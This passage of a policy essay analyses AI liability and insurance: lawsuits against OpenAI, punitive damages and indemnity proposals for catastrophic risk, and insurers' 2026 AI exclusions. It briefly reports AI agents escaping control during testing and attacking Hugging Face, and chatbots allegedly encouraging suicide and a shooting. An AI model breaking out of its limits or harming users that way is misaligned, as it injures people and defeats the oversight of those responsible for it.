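The suit uses two legal theories. The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public when it promised to monitor its models and test them securely. He seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. For example, a defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

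The second theory is public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a large part of the community. A California appeals court accepted a broad version of it in 2017, upholding a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, partly because it did not want judges to take over the regulation of products. Bonta has to show the danger is continuing, so the later incidents matter to his case as much as the July attack.

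A ruling for California could establish that a developer's safety promises are enforceable and that careless testing can be a nuisance even if no customer uses the model. It would not decide whether a model is a product. It also would not settle what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, because restitution under the competition law generally returns money the defendant received, not money a victim spent on repairs.

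### A suit to stop development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked another San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same competition law but does not ask for compensation. Unlike an injured person, who has to prove that a particular company caused a past loss, the nonprofits want a court to prevent future harm. Much of their evidence consists of executives' warnings, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

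Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, who can use the competition law only if the practice cost them money or property, although California's courts have let organizations count resources they diverted to fight it. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry that Congress is deciding how to regulate. If the suit fails for either reason, its failure will be weak evidence about how injury claims would fare. The warnings could still matter in injury cases. A developer that has publicly predicted a danger will struggle to call it unforeseeable, which also gives executives a reason to say less about the risks.

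### Is a model a product?

Conway's ruling concerned an app that its maker offered to the public. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) groups the ruling with the social media cases, in which courts also looked at what a design does. A model that a developer licenses to other businesses is harder to classify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and product liability generally covers only things someone has sold or distributed. Victims of an accident during testing would therefore have to prove negligence or persuade a court that the testing was abnormally dangerous.

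Negligence law's general duty of care covers injuries to people and damage to property, but courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses. If a break-in destroyed nothing, a company that spent $5 million investigating it might recover none of the money. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional harm when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, as a break-in clearly would.

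### What counts as reasonable care

Courts usually treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, although few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem would therefore not be a complete defense to a negligence claim.

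A company's own rules can also count against it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and a jury in an injury case could treat such a breach as evidence of carelessness. That risk may encourage developers to write vaguer policies. RAND's primer offers a partial remedy, which is for outside groups to publish safety standards that courts can compare a developer's conduct against.

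### When the user is also to blame

The April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University led to a lawsuit over misuse, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In their own suit, the Raines can point to hundreds of flagged messages as evidence of what OpenAI could have known. If such flags decide these cases, developers may prefer not to scan conversations at all, the same problem Wilkinson saw with liability for websites.

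A court can divide fault between the user and the developer. Suppose California law governed a killing that caused $1 million of economic loss and $10 million of other harm, and a jury assigned 80% of the fault to the killer and 20% to the developer. California makes each party liable for all of the economic loss but only its own share of the rest, so the developer could owe $3 million, or about 27% of the total. Owing only part of the total weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm, but much less than a ruling that the killer's crime broke the chain of causation, which would leave the developer owing nothing.

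### Proving a defect nobody can explain

California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a defective design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states expect the plaintiff to identify a feasible safer design. California's second test suits AI well, because plaintiffs who cannot explain why a model behaved as it did can still make the developer justify the design.

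A malfunction doctrine would help elsewhere, but the usual definition of a malfunction fits AI badly. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, published in the ALI Adviser, explains why. The American Law Institute (ALI), whose summaries of the law many judges follow, currently defines a malfunction as a departure from the product's design, because when physical products malfunction, the cause is nearly always a manufacturing fault. But every copy of an AI model can match its design perfectly and still do something its developer never wanted.

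Causation is harder to prove. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whatever the model wrote, just as some people fell ill by coincidence after their swine flu shots. The transcripts give families an unusually complete record of the conversation, but experts will still disagree about what the person would have done without it.

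### Precedents and model releases

Garcia's case lasted about 15 months from complaint to settlement. OpenAI released GPT-5 about as long after GPT-4o, the model Raine used. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, two weeks after the judge coordinated the cases, so any jury will judge a product that OpenAI has already withdrawn. A verdict could still guide later designs if it concerned an issue that also applies to newer models, such as when to end a conversation or alert a parent.

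Courts can act faster when they only have to decide what one company should do next. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The following week a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)), but the order created no rule for other developers.

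Conway's and Seeborg's decisions, like Bloom's in the Tesla case, do not bind other courts. Garcia was the case furthest along toward an appeals court ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech, or whether a model's supplier is liable for another company's app, but it settled. The settlement also left open whether a jury would accept that a chatbot caused a suicide.

The coordinated cases in San Francisco are the most likely to produce an answer, but they may take years. California's social media addiction cases took about three years to go from coordination to a first verdict. At that pace, the first jury verdict in a ChatGPT case would come in early 2029, unless OpenAI settles before then.

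## Harms larger than an AI developer can pay

If an AI accident killed 10,000 people and courts awarded $5 million for each death, the developer would owe $50 billion. A developer with less than that would be judgment-proof. As Weil points out, it would have no financial reason to care how far the harm exceeded its assets.

A ruling after a chatbot injures one person can still change the next model, but a catastrophe may leave no money to collect or no court to hear the case. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil puts human extinction in this category, along with disasters that stop the legal system from working and harms too large for anyone to insure. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. Experts disagree widely about how likely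 these cases are, but a court ruling that has to come afterward can't deter any of them.

Trout considered which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed investors to put in more money just after a disaster. Both have grown since, but no developer could pay for a harm as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

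### Punitive damages for a smaller accident

Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when conduct that risked a catastrophe causes an accident small enough to compensate. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk as well as for the actual harm.

Suppose releasing a model creates a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the second accident would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million from the smaller accident and $100 million from the larger one. A $30 million safeguard that halves both risks would prevent $55 million of expected harm.

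If courts award only compensatory damages, the safeguard saves the developer $5 million on the smaller accident. The safeguard saves only another $500,000 on the larger one, even if the developer has $100 billion to lose, so the developer wouldn't buy it. To charge the developer the missing $100 million on average, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because that accident happens only 10% of the time. The safeguard would then save the developer about $55 million, and the developer would buy it.

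That award is ten times the compensatory damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Courts also generally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer can create a serious risk without either.

Juries would set the punitive award after hearing experts disagree about the risk. Weil is not very worried about juries' mistakes, because developers respond to the award they expect, and errors in both directions would cancel out. But the errors cancel out only if the developer can pay the largest awards. In the interview, Weil gives the example of a one in a million chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, that is $80 billion of expected harm. If the smaller accident had a 10% chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $800 billion, which would bankrupt most developers.

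A developer might also prevent the smaller accident without making the catastrophe any less likely. In the example, a $20 million patch that did this would save the developer $110 million in expected payments but prevent only $10 million of harm. The developer would then pay nothing for the remaining catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the larger risk. This is the right principle, but a jury would find it hard to apply to a model whose behavior its own developer cannot explain.

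The proposal's main attraction is that legislators do not have to know how to make AI safe. They would still need to act early, because developers will give less weight to a rule that courts may never adopt.

### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate these risks consistently, or that suitable smaller accidents would be easy to find. He also thinks developers might respond to such an indirect threat by hiring better lawyers. He proposes that the government indemnify developers against uninsurable disasters and charge them for it in advance.

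Developers would have to participate above a threshold of "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate their probability in a survey. In the example above, the developer would pay $100 million before training the model. If the safeguard cut the fee to $50 million, the developer would have reason to buy it even if no accident happened.

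But the fee has to reflect the safeguard. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute and fixing the scale between surveys, which might be a year apart. Unless the program also adjusted the fee for each company, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same effective compute. Trout criticizes the government's old nuclear indemnity fees for a similar fault, because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power.

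Developers know the most about their models but would want a low fee. To get honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose 30% of respondents put the risk of a disaster above one in 1,000, but respondents typically predicted that only 20% would. Under Prelec's formula, each person who gave that answer scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. If the other 70% chose a lower risk and the typical prediction for that answer was 80%, each of them scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who sees a high risk expects that answer to be more common than others predict, and expects to score best by giving it. The method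 works only if respondents believe that most others are being honest.

Trout would make most of the respondents independent experts. The government could also exclude a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, so that understating the risk would only help its competitors. Developers could still agree to lower one another's fees by understating the risk, so he would fine collusion heavily and reward people who reported it.

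These precautions address dishonesty but not error. If most experts sincerely underestimate a risk, the fee will be too low, and rare disasters provide little feedback to correct it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

He would spend some of the revenue on safety research. Any developer can use a competitor's published findings, so each has a reason to let others pay for the research. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concedes that liability alone does not solve this problem. Trout proposes quadratic financing, a matching formula that favors projects with many contributors. It adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. A project that received the same $4 million from one developer would get no match.

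No government could compensate victims after human extinction. For that risk, the fee is simply a tax on dangerous training.

### When insurance makes a company safer

Trout's 2025 paper is about catastrophes that private insurers could still cover. He argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard if the company's incentives were already poor and the insurer does enough to correct them.

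Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and an $8 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the start-up can lose at most the $5 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 million a year and the safeguard saves it only $2.5 million. With compulsory insurance for the full harm, a fair premium is $20 million. If the insurer charges half as much to a company with the safeguard, the start-up saves $10 million, so it buys the safeguard. If the insurer sets the premium by revenue alone, the safeguard saves nothing, and the start-up has less reason to buy it than it had without insurance.

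Trout concluded, to his surprise, that the race for customers, overconfident founders, and the temptation to leave safety research to competitors matter more than developers' limited assets. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from research that made them all safer. American car insurers funded crash tests for this reason.

He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. If he is right, higher premiums might not change their behavior much either. Refusing cover may then be an insurer's strongest tool, provided the law bars developers from operating uninsured.

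Trout therefore favors a narrow mandate. A few major developers would have to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, buying the cover from one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned together. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is not independent enough to restrain its owner. A broad mandate covering routine claims would do less good, since customers and ordinary liability already discourage many small accidents.

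A mutual would have its own conflict of interest, because its members could agree on weak standards that suited them all. Each member would have a reason to want strict standards, since it would be paying for the others' accidents, but nuclear operators also shared accident costs and began inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain from these policies. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

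### The warning from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. They explain that companies hid many cyberattacks, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, which then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

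Insurers judged their customers' security with long questionnaires that missed important technical details. Most premiums depended on the customer's revenue or industry, as in the unfavorable version of the start-up example. An insurer that demanded closer inspection risked losing customers to a less demanding competitor. Insurers also had little evidence about which precautions worked best, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of written records that a plaintiff might obtain.

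Schwarcz and Wolff think most of these problems will be worse for AI. They conclude that insurers may help developers avoid liability without making their models safer, and they prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that testing an AI model costs insurers much less than testing a nuclear plant. Even crude premiums would rise with the scale of a developer's activity and so discourage reckless growth. He would make developers liable for catastrophes even without proof of fault, to stop insurers from spending on lawyers instead of safety.

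The point about crude premiums is sound, but it applies more to how much AI a company deploys than to how carefully the company deploys it. Testing also has limits. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot properly evaluate the most advanced models because developers restrict access and the public tests have become too easy. Testing can also be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

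Trout's best evidence on pricing comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers were much closer to the actual rate. This shows that insurers can sometimes price a rare risk with little data, but it doesn't show that their premiums made operators more careful.

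The two sides disagree more about what insurers can achieve than about policy. Both want companies to disclose more about incidents and safeguards, which would help a regulator even if the insurance market failed.

### What insurers would cover in 2026

In 2026, many insurers prepared to cover less. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, began offering three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The other two remove only some of this cover.

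More than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Insurers may not use the exclusions even when they have approval. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. W. R. Berkley's version would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of a false accusation.

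In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered (Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

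An insurance exclusion does not reduce what a company owes its victims. It may make a wealthy company more careful, since no insurer will share the loss. But the victims of a small business are worse off, because the business may be unable to pay without insurance.

Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. AIUC offers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass an audit with quarterly tests. This is closer to the inspection that cyber insurers avoided.

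These amounts are far smaller than a frontier developer's possible liabilities. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, which would pay for 60 deaths at $5 million each. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers.

Insurers especially fear many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 20. If the losses would all come from the same flaw in a model every business uses, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products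 and exclusions and concluded that customers' shared dependence on a few models was the clearest new obstacle to insurance. They relied mostly on insurers' public statements, so they could not tell which claims insurers would pay.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop modeled on nuclear insurance. It cites a report by AIUC and others, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, that suggested about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, then federal money. CSIS would wait for better data on losses before putting the backstop into effect. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI is uninsurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. They may be right about ordinary business losses, but a larger market would not cover a $10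 trillion disaster.

### What a legislature would have to decide

| Rule | What the legislature must settle in advance | When the developer pays | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shield | Which companies and harms it covers | Never, for those harms | The developer has no legal reason to prevent them |
| Liability cap | The maximum, and who pays above it | After an accident, or through premiums if the law requires insurance | Harm above the cap costs the developer nothing |
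| Weil's punitive damages | When courts may award them, and which harms count as uninsurable | After a smaller accident | No smaller accident happens, or the award is too large to pay |
| Trout's indemnity | Who must join, how to value disasters, and how to run the survey | Before each training run | Experts misjudge the risk, or the fee ignores safeguards |
| Narrow insurance mandate | How much cover, for which harms, and from whom | Through regular premiums | The insurer cannot tell which developers are safer |

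A liability shield with no charge is the easiest of these to write because it requires no estimate of the risk. Under Trout's indemnity, the developer would also not pay after a catastrophe, but it would pay for the risk beforehand. This is the hardest to run because the government would have to price the risk of disasters that have never happened. Weil's proposal leaves the pricing to juries, who would at least have a real accident to examine.

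If a legislature shields developers from liability, it can't rely on insurers to keep them careful. Comments published in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. Under Illinois SB 3444, for example, a developer that qualified for the bill's liability shield would have had little reason to insure against careless mistakes that led to a critical harm.

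Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would make customers pay twice for some injuries, through their own health insurance and through higher prices that cover the company's liability insurance. This objection is strongest for routine injuries, which Trout's mandate would exclude. Health insurance also does not discourage a developer from taking a catastrophic risk.
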